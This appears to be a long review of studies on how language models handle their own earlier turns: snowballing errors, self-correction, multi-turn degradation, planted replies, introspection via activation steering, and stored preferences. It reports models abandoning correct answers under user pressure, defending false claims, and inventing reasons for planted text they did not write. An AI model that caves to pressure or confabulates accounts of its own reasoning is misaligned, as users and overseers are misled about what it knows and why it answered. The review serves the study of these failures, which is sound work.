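| Prime numbers | 67.8 | 36.9 | 74.8 | 92.5 |
| Senators | 30.6 | 68.6 | 87.0 | 74.3 |
| Flights | 82.0 | 96.6 | 88.4 | 94.3 |
| Average | 60.1 | 67.4 | 83.4 | 87.0 |

(The paper's own counts for ChatGPT and the senators, 98 out of 153, give 64% instead of 68.6%.)

The researchers attribute the errors to the models answering before they explained. ChatGPT began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 96% of the time. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is too little to test a large number for primality or trace a route through a network, so the first word is partly a guess. Once "No" is in the context, the most likely continuation is an explanation of why the number isn't prime, and such explanations contain factors. This can happen without the model drawing any conclusion about itself, since it only has to continue the text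 coherently, whoever wrote the "No".

The recognition rates for the prime numbers may be somewhat too high. Since every number was prime, "no" was the correct answer to every question about a factor, and GPT-4 had also answered "no" to three quarters of the original questions. A model that tends to answer "no" to questions about numbers would pass this test without checking anything. Adding some numbers with real factors would show how well GPT-4 can tell real factors from false ones. The results for the flight questions are more convincing, because the new conversation also included the list of flights and the model only had to look up one entry.

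Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. But 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could recognise as false in a separate conversation, so a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to others. Most leading models now reason before they reply, which makes the answer-first format behind the 2023 results less common.

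### The same mistake under two labels

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because the mistake is in its own turn. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by testing the same error in two places. In the simplest example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. The harder examples are maths problems with a mistake in the working.

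Tsui calls the difference the blind spot and defines it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{share answered correctly after the error in the model's turn}}{\text{share answered correctly after the error in the user's turn}}$$

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open-weight models that do not reason separately, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

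These conditions differ in the position of the error as well as its label. The model must write a whole reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own turn, the answer already looks finished, and in the published 1 + 1 example the model ends its turn there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the label from the position, and makes no claim about authorship. Closing the model's wrong turn and adding a neutral user message, such as "Please continue", would make the model write a full reply in that condition too.

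Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that it is largely due to models stopping too early. The table shows the percentage of times that four models, and a reasoning version of each, reached the right answer after an error in their own turn.

| Model | Error only | Error followed by "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
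| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |

These models could evidently correct most of the errors. But every item in the test starts from a wrong answer, so the figures don't show how many right answers a model would give up after the same "Wait" prompt, which strongly hints that something is wrong.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the text that developers use to train models to follow instructions. In five common collections of such text, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Models trained on this text learn to imitate polished answers whose writers had already removed their mistakes. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in the first and 170 in the second. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the first collection,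 nearly all of them unrelated to maths, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The label or position has some effect of its own. Tsui shifted the activations of two small models towards those produced when the same error appeared in the user's turn, and both models corrected more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in another way.

The 64.5% also applies only to planted errors. When the user presented models with errors they had actually made and left uncorrected, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. The 64.5% compares how well a model corrects its own errors with how well it corrects the user's, while the smaller figures are shares of all the uncorrected errors, including many the model could not have corrected. Tsui treats the smaller figures as a lower limit on the errors a model knew enough to catch, but even that is uncertain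 because a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In snowballing, each false claim supports the mistake before it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models also make more mistakes after earlier ones that give the new mistakes no support. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each worth a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user named one word, and the model added its value to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the main group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

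Researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with planted totals and varied how many were wrong. They scored each turn separately so that an early mistake would not count against later totals. With a perfect history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost always right at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the number of wrong totals in the history rose. Larger models handled long conversations better but were no less sensitive to errors in the history.

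A wrong total forty turns earlier gives the model no reason to add 7 and 12 incorrectly now. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model is continuing a pattern, much as it picks up a task from a few examples. If the conversation shows an assistant that is often wrong, the most likely next reply is another wrong one. This could reflect a conclusion about itself, roughly "I am bad at this", but a model predicting any unreliable speaker would do the same. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it always put the wrong totals in the model's own turns. Telling the model that a different assistant had written the first 99 totals would help distinguish them.

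Models also copied the form of their earlier turns. When the researchers asked them to show their working but removed it from earlier turns, the models stopped showing it after a few turns, apparently because the history now showed the assistant giving only answers. Keeping the working in the history prevented this, but errors in the history still led to more errors.

Qwen3 models trained to reason, however, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong, and the reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a right answer instead of a likely continuation. Qwen3 also drops its reasoning from earlier turns, which may help it start fresh on each turn.

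For Gemma 3 12B without such reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved performance. This works for a running total because the model needs only the last figure, but few tasks are like that. Instructing models to check their previous total before each addition had mixed results. Gemma models improved at first, but the checks then filled up their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

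### Questions that arrive in pieces

Users often leave out details, though they seldom plant errors. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 complete tasks, such as maths problems, short programs and database queries, and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed each task one piece at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that is told about the melting last may already have answered three hours. The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting.

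Across 15 models from 2024 and 2025, performance was on average 39% lower in these conversations than when the model received the whole task at once. Listing all the pieces in one message restored performance to 95% of the original level, so the rewording caused little of the drop. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. A model's best attempts at a given task were only somewhat worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

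Laban and Hayashi argue that models answer too early and then rely too much on what they wrote. In the maths and programming tasks, models scored 30.9 out of 100 when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the final fifth. However, a conversation stopped as soon as the model gave the right answer, so a successful first attempt was always in the last turn. If the researchers measured timing against the conversation's actual length, as their description suggests, those successes automatically counted as late attempts. Early guesses may well do harm, but probably less than these scores imply.

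The length of the answers is better evidence that models hold on to their earlier attempts. Models that received a task in pieces and still wrote a correct program used 27% more code than models that received the whole task at once. They seem to have patched their earlier versions instead of starting again.

Clinging is not the only problem, because models also lost track of what the user had said. When the task was to summarise documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the last summary were to documents from the eighth turn and only 8% to those from the second or third. To see how much such forgetting mattered, Laban and Hayashi ended some conversations with a message that repeated every piece of the task. These were the average scores on four of the six tasks:

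| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, then repeated in full | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The repetition recovered about half of the loss. Forgetting cannot easily explain the other half, since the final message contained everything the model needed. The earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts, was still in the context and lowered the score.

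In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that models fail because of a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, not because they have become less capable. A model given only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" has to guess what the user wants, and it could reasonably guess that the user wants an immediate answer. This could explain why models answer too early, but it explains less well why they still fail after a message that states the whole task.

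Reasoning didn't protect models here. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others, although the Qwen3 reasoning models had been immune to errors in the running totals. Reasoning can correct a running total because the model already has all the numbers and can add them again, but it can't reveal at the first turn that the snowballs melt. The two reasoning models also wrote replies a third longer than the rest. Laban and Hayashi suspect that the longer replies contained more assumptions, which the models later mistook for the user's requirements.

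Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison in September 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points when the task came in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16, GPT-4o lost 19, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21 and Qwen3-14B lost 22. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the 2025 study, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable. In the newer study, GPT-5.6 Luna improved on GPT-4o by less than six points. The researchers limited every reply to 1,000 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

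### Removing the model's earlier turns

If a model's earlier answers cause its later errors, removing those answers should reduce the errors. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's replies before the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again.

In the tasks with a clear right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%), raising the success rate from 69% to 75%. The average score over all tasks and models rose by only 2.7 points, but results varied widely. Scores rose by 22 points for tasks that required the model to call software functions and fell by 13 for programming, where a later version often builds on an earlier one. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by 15 points on average.

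Some failures would have become successes even with the earlier turns left in place, because regenerating a reply can change the result even at temperature zero. The researchers checked this on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, most of them chosen from failures. Blanking the earlier turns raised the score by 36 points more than regenerating the last reply with the history intact. The removal itself therefore helped in those conversations, but 40 hand-picked cases from one small model are weak evidence about the other models.

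The researchers also blanked one turn at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, blanking at least one of the turns improved the result. They tried about six changes per conversation, so some of these improvements could have happened by chance, and the figure doesn't show that most failures depend on a single bad turn. In the Qwen3-14B check, 57 of 219 single changes did better than an unedited rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. A turn's recency hardly predicted whether blanking it would help.

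A similar problem appears in real users' conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 729 messages from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 14.3% of the replies wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. In one case, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The first program was still in the context, and the model copied a setting from it that belonged only to UMAP, which caused a bug.

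Huang and colleagues then took 96 of the flagged cases and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge found no carry-over in any of them. This rules out length as the cause, but it is not very surprising, because a model can't carry over a UMAP setting from text that doesn't contain one. The researchers also reran only the cases that had gone wrong, and some of those might have gone right on a second try even with the earlier replies unchanged.

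Older ChatGPT models had written the earlier replies in the original conversations, so GPT-5.2 was repeating their mistakes. It cannot have been defending a view it had expressed in a previous turn, and an attitude stored in its weights would explain the repetition only if GPT-5.2 shared the older models' errors. In one case with replaced text, GPT-5.2 accepted the label that attributed the nonsense to it, apologised for its "earlier replies" and called them "unrelated garbage text".

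These removal experiments show that earlier text matters, but removing the text also removes the information that the model wrote it. A test for contextual self-inference would have to keep the wrong program in the context and attribute it to another assistant. Kumaran and colleagues did this with one-letter answers, and Gemma's tendency to stick with them disappeared. A wrong program attributed to another assistant would probably keep more of its influence than a one-letter answer did, because the model can also copy code from it.

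### Right answers abandoned under challenge

The same models that persist with wrong answers often give up right ones when a user objects. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, science and common sense. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and followed up only on questions that a model had answered correctly.

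The follow-ups came in eight forms. Three added no information ("Are you sure?", a flat disagreement and an insult). Three others appealed to the user's hurt feelings, the user's expertise or what most people think. In the last two, the user either openly proposed a wrong answer or pretended to agree with the model while naming a wrong answer, much like the calm misreports in Wu's experiment. The model received either the same message repeatedly or all eight in random order.

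The test scores a model by how long it holds on. If $s_i$ is 1 when the model is right in round $i$ and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s_i\,\gamma^i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each round counts for less than half as much as the one before, so an early wrong answer lowers the score by more than right answers in all later rounds can raise it. With $\gamma$ at 0.4, a model that is right only in the first of four rounds scores 1, while a model that is wrong only in the first round scores 0.62. This weighting suits a patient who asks once more and then acts on the reply. Among models that are wrong in the first round, those that return to the right answer sooner score higher.

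Whether challenges do harm overall depends on how selectively a model gives way. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $r$ the share of those that the model abandons, and $w$ the share of wrong answers that it puts right. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,w - a\,r$$

A model that starts at 80% accuracy must correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones to improve its accuracy. Suppose it corrects 60% of its wrong answers and abandons 30% of its right ones. Although it changes wrong answers at twice the rate of right ones, its accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. A test that starts only from right answers measures the rate of abandoning them, $r$, and one that starts only from mistakes, like Tsui's, measures something close to the rate of correcting them, $w$. Neither test alone can show whether a model responds well to criticism.

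The user's next message largely determines which failure occurs. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer when it received no advice, but usually did when the advice disagreed. The model and the kind of question were the same, so it makes little sense to describe GPT-4o as generally prone to either keeping or abandoning its answers. A model tends to keep a wrong answer when the user doesn't question it or only adds another detail, and may abandon a right answer when the user objects.

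How easily a model can check an answer also matters, because a model that can work it out again in a few tokens has less reason to rely on an earlier statement, whether its own or someone else's. Models in Tsui's test readily told the user that 1 + 1 is not 3, and Gemma usually rejected a forged answer when the question was which of two numbers was even. Few people or models, however, know the latitude of a small town to within a few degrees, so they have little knowledge to weigh against an adviser's opinion.

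*Firm or Fickle?* also proposes a remedy: supplying the model's confidence, which the transcript leaves out, when it writes its next answer. This made answers more stable without lowering accuracy. But the test begins with right answers, so stability can only help there, and a confident model may hold on to its mistakes just as firmly.

The confidence measure is also inflated by its wording. It averages the log probabilities of a whole phrase, "The correct answer:" followed by the choice, and the fixed words are almost certain once the model has learned the format. If the phrase has five tokens and the model gives its chosen letter only a 50% probability, the measure is $0.5^{1/5}$, or about 87%. A model given this figure would be working from a large overstatement of its earlier confidence.

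### Which remedy fits which cause

An uncorrected mistake can have at least four causes, and a remedy that removes one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Cause | Fresh context | Blanking earlier answers | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model commits to an answer before working it out | No help if the user asks the same question in the same way | No help, for the same reason | Removes most of the errors |
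| It copies the pattern of its earlier turns | Removes the pattern | Removes the pattern | Worked for Qwen3 models trained to reason, but not for models merely told to show their working |
| It loses track of the task | Helps if the user restates everything in one message | Little help, and may delete work it needs | Did not help o3 or DeepSeek-R1 |
| It treats its old answer as evidence | Removes the evidence | Removes the evidence | Helps if the model works the answer out again instead of defending it |

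The fresh context in the 2023 study worked because the question had changed. GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9791, but asking again in a new conversation whether 9791 is prime would probably have produced another "No". A user can therefore check a doubtful answer by asking about one of the claims that support it, or by asking for the working first.

When a user has given a task in pieces, starting a new conversation with all the details in one message addresses both the model's forgetting and the influence of its old attempts. It also discards useful work, as the programming results show. The user can avoid some of that loss by asking the model for a short summary of the requirements and carrying over only the parts of the old attempts that still work, provided that they check the summary for the model's own assumptions.

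Of the four causes, these studies give the least direct support to models using an old answer as evidence. Copying explains the running totals, early commitment explains the false factors, and a half-finished program influences the next version regardless of who wrote it. Gemma's one-letter answers are still the clearest sign that authorship matters. Using an old answer as evidence may also be the only cause that a remedy should not always remove, because the answer can be the only trace of reasoning that the provider has deleted.

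## Secret choices and measurements inside the model

A model's earlier answer is evidence of what it believes only if the model had committed to something before answering. Researchers cannot tell this from the transcript alone, so they have looked for such commitments by asking models to keep a choice secret and by measuring or altering the activations that precede an answer.

### An object nobody picked

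*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and keep it in mind, but the chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. If it had settled on one object at the start, it should have named that object every time.

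*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares this with a "surprise" version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler. That version starts with no object, and the questions and answers gradually produce one.

If a model reveals different objects on different reruns, that is evidence against an early choice. Revealing the same object every time would not prove that the model chose it early, though. A model might reveal the number 7 on every rerun because 7 is its most likely answer whenever someone asks for a number.

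Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a secret number without asking models to reveal it. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. Suppose a model settles on one number in each conversation, before it hears the question, and answers honestly. If it settles on 7 in 60% of conversations, it will say yes to 7 in about 60% of the conversations that ask about 7. Whichever numbers it prefers, the ten rates must add up to 1:

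$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the user asks about } i) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less, because they said no to nearly every number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to 1, but the May and November versions had totals of 0. The August version's total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so its total with ten numbers was probably close to 1 by coincidence.

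A model that treats each guess as unlikely to be correct should produce a total near 0. But the test assumes honest answers, so a model that has a number in mind but won't admit that a guess is correct could also produce this result.

In another game, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games and GPT-4o in 86.5%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable secret object, but that cannot be the main cause. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79% of games when they named the object at every step, and in 72.5% when they also supplied the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on.

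### Ten options and a secret choice

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, designed a game in which a model could not hold different secrets in different conversations. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, saw ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." Shkolnikov's program inserted the reply "DONE" itself, so every conversation contained the same text up to that point, and each model computed the same activations every time.

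Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen and read the probabilities of the ten possible answers. In other versions, the context already contained a choice, either written into the prompt or drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities.

| What the context contained before the question | The model's later answer |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Spread across the ten options |
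| "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" | About 99.9% of the probability on option 8 |
| An option drawn from the model's own probabilities | Favoured the drawn option in about 99% of cases |

Shkolnikov stresses that this does not show that models cannot hold a hidden choice, since both models reliably kept one that was in the context. But that choice was hidden only within the game, because the prompt stated it explicitly and the model just had to read it.

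The experiment also doesn't rule out that the model silently makes the same choice in every run. If it always settled on option 8, for example, its activations would also be identical each time. The variation in its answers is evidence against a firm choice of this kind, but not against a slight leaning towards one option.

A model's secret choice can vary between runs of the same prompt only if the model writes something down, because the only random step is the software's selection of each token. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot could record the object it has chosen in a monologue hidden from the user. Reasoning models can now do this if their earlier reasoning stays in the context. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues that language agents need a private working memory.

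The models' explanations also followed the recorded choice. When Shkolnikov asked them to complete a sentence beginning "I chose index N because", they explained whichever option had been drawn at random, so their reasons could not have been memories of why that option won. When the prompt also supplied a reason for the choice, the models repeated it.

This resembles self-perception, as do the excuses that models made for swapped words, but a model could explain a stranger's choice just as easily. Shkolnikov didn't compare models' explanations of their own choices with their explanations of a stranger's.

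Luo and colleagues had earlier repeatedly asked models about a secret and interpreted their changing answers as a drift in belief. In the game, Shkolnikov found similar drift when the context contained no choice and almost none when it did. Some drift would have been sensible for a model with no secret, because the answers to yes-or-no questions in the scripted game gradually ruled out every option except 8.

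Training gives a model little reason to prefer one numbered option over another, but its weights may already favour a particular view of rent control or Putin. The guessing games therefore show what happens when the weights don't strongly favour any answer. Bem expected people to rely on their own behaviour in similar cases.

### Answers that form before the words

A language model can give much the same answer each time it is asked an open-ended question. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B eight requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and generated 50 replies to each. The version trained as an assistant kept returning to the same few topics, while the version without that training varied much more. An assistant that names the same food in most conversations has something like a stored preference, though not necessarily a strong one.

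Measurements of a model's activations can show when its answer becomes settled. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied models that had two documents supporting different answers. A measure computed from the activations while the model was forming its answer predicted which document the model would follow, scoring 0.994 for a Qwen model and 0.980 for a Gemma model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure was much weaker for the Qwen model at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) likewise found that a model's eventual answer became stable before the model stated it, including when the answer was wrong.

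A model can thus settle on an answer after the user asks the question but before the answer appears in the transcript. If the model later reports that it "thought" the answer, the report is accurate about the moments before it responded but gives little evidence about any longer-standing view.

### Whether Claude meant to say "bread"

If a model's activations contain an answer before the model writes it, the model could later compare what it wrote with what it had been about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic on nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1.

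The user showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey filled the model's turn with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident, and models typically called it an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added a pattern associated with bread to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the planted word. To get this pattern, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. With the pattern added, Opus 4.1 could accept "bread" as intended and invent a reason for having thought of it. In the published example, it then backed away from this explanation because it was so strange.

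As a control, the researchers added the pattern for a randomly chosen word to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In Opus 4.1, the matching pattern had a larger effect. In a second control, they added the bread pattern after the planted word, while the model processed the user's follow-up question, and this did not have a similar effect. An active bread pattern at the time of the verdict was therefore not enough to produce the result.

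Lindsey used 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a planted word, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word. The paper gives the success rates only in charts. It reports that disowning fell significantly for Opus 4.1 when Lindsey altered layers slightly past the middle of the network, and that it fell more for Opus 4 and 4.1 than for the other models. The comparison between models uses the layer and strength that worked best for each, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. In a separate test, Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had added to its activations, and it succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never claimed to notice a concept.

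The visible conversation was identical with and without the bread pattern, so the words alone cannot explain why the verdict changed. The model must have used its activations from the earlier sentence, which goes beyond self-perception based on visible behaviour. Lindsey's definition of introspection excludes conclusions that a model draws by reading its own earlier output, as it would in contextual self-inference.

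But the activations that changed the verdict may not have recorded an intention. The bread pattern may have changed what the model associated with the sentence, so that "bread" became a sensible response to it. Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy the sentence, to check that the pattern had not simply overwritten it, but a model could copy the words correctly and still associate them with bread. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a fairly narrow mechanism for checking how likely an output was, given the activations before it.

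### Support from other models

G. and Lindsey, who is an author of both papers, found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food, planted "Haggis is" as the start of its answer, and asked whether someone else had written those words. For five of the eight topics, the model reliably reported short planted openings, with probabilities between 56% and 99%. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability of reporting a planted opening fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

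The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it needs to give a verdict. It also worked in reverse. When the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in activations from a request about another topic could make it report that someone had planted its answer. This happened for all eight topics, though three of them required the right timing.

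The researchers interpret the activations at the user's words as a stored intention to discuss a topic. A simpler possibility is that activations from "Describe haggis" carry the information that the user asked about haggis, which would make "Haggis is" an ordinary reply. This does not explain as easily why the model flagged "Haggis is" before the replacement, since those words are a reasonable start to an answer about an interesting food.

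Two criticisms concern the test in which the model has to detect an added concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether models that detect the concept represent their own internal state or merely react to an irregularity and then report it. It also describes Lederman and Mahowald's argument that models can notice that something is odd without reliably identifying what. These criticisms carry less weight for the bread experiment, where a matching pattern made the model less likely to object and the effect depended on the pattern's content.

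Models may also react differently to their own text when nobody asks who wrote it. G. and Lindsey had five models read replies written by themselves and by one another. Each model spread its probabilities over fewer possible next tokens when reading its own replies. Llama-3.1-70B did this even when its replies appeared in the user's turn, so the assistant label was not responsible for the effect, though it did strengthen it. The effect was essentially absent in models of about two billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

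This could give a model a sign of authorship that doesn't depend on the label, but that wouldn't mean the model uses the sign to decide what it believes. Text to which a model assigns high probability may simply make the next words easier to predict, as a familiar style does for a human reader.

### When the planted text is plausible

A random word such as "bread" is easy to disown. Wang and colleagues used more natural text that argued for one side of an everyday preference. They kept only questions on which a model chose the same side in all seven phrasings, so each model already had a fairly stable preference. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of texts arguing against its preference, depending on how the researchers planted them. It never disowned untampered text.

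The model therefore accepted most planted texts as its own. More insistent or detailed questions raised detection considerably, to 95% for planted reasoning with the most effective prompt, so the low rates were partly due to how the researchers asked.

Recognising a planted text as foreign and resisting it were also partly separate. When the planted text was a complete earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without disowning the turn in 28% of cases, and disowned the turn but went along with it in 4%. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model disowned the text, while a mismatch with its preference mainly affected whether it returned to that preference.

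### When "factual" answers change sides

These experiments examine what was already settled inside a model before it responded. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens inside a model after it responds, mainly using Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and recorded its activations at the word "yes" or "no". They then fitted a formula that gives the activations a higher score for factual answers than for false ones. If $\phi$ is this score, $q$ a question, $a^+$ its factual answer and $a^-$ its false one, the overall separation is

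$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\right]$$

In an invented example, the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the false answer scores −1, so the margin (factual minus false) is 3. If the scores swap, the margin becomes −3, and in the model's activations, the false answer is now on the side that used to mean "factual".

Such a swap occurred when the user announced that it was opposite day and the conversation contained a few reversed answers. The margin then turned negative even for basic science. The formula had evidently measured something closer to which answer was expected in the conversation than to which answer was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify factual answers in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

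They then inserted two long conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The improved measure stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions about the topic of each conversation. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way, as these percentages of correct answers show:

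| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The scoring counts a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions avoid that problem, and the reversal was complete on those questions. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker change in its activations, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change.

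### A changed belief or a changed role

Lampinen and colleagues favour a change of role as the explanation. Their best evidence comes from a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the measure swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. An actor reading both parts would be expected to switch like this, but a belief would not normally reverse with every message. In another test, the researchers ended the chakra conversation with an added exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, and the measure moved part of the way back.

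Recency could produce some of the same pattern. In an alternating argument, the latest message supports whichever side has just spoken, so text near the end of the context could move the measure even if the model isn't playing a role. Giving each side several messages in a row would help to separate the two explanations.

Stories changed the measure much less than conversations did, even though the story was in the model's own turn. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed it. A story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious changed it somewhat more, but far less than the consciousness conversation did. Text about a topic in a turn labelled as the model's is not enough to produce the larger effect, and it seems to matter whether the assistant appears to assert what the text says.

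That distinction could reflect contextual self-inference, since an assertion is better evidence of belief than a story is, but an actor continuing a part would make it too. Gemma's activations changed in much the same way whether it had written its side of the consciousness conversation or been given it, so the change didn't require Gemma to have written the words. There was no comparison with a conversation in which the user made the same claims and the assistant made none.

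The model's weights stayed the same during the conversations, so no stored attitude changed. Within a conversation, "role" and "belief" are harder to separate, because the helpful assistant that answers correctly at the start is also a role the model learned in training. It is more useful to look at how far the change extends. Gemma still answered 95% of general questions correctly after calling itself a god, which suggests that the conversation changed what it would say on one topic rather than its view of the world.

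The conversation may also have changed what the measure tracks. Including opposite day in the fitting removed one known confusion between truth and the expected answer, but a long conversation could create another. Lampinen and colleagues found a related problem when they altered activations just before Gemma answered. A change that pushed it towards "yes" on chakra questions in an empty context pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation. Anyone measuring an open-weight model's attitude to Putin before and after an essay would likewise have to check that the measurement still tracked attitude after the essay.

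## Tests for preferences stored in training

A more direct test for an attitude in a model's weights is to ask about it in separate conversations, where the model has no earlier turn to draw conclusions from or stay consistent with. If its answers still agree, the agreement must come from the weights or from the wording of the questions.

### Coherent choices without a history

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They sampled each choice independently, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

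They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average for $x$ is higher by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. A good fit means one ranking explains most of the choices.

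If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. When these models could answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

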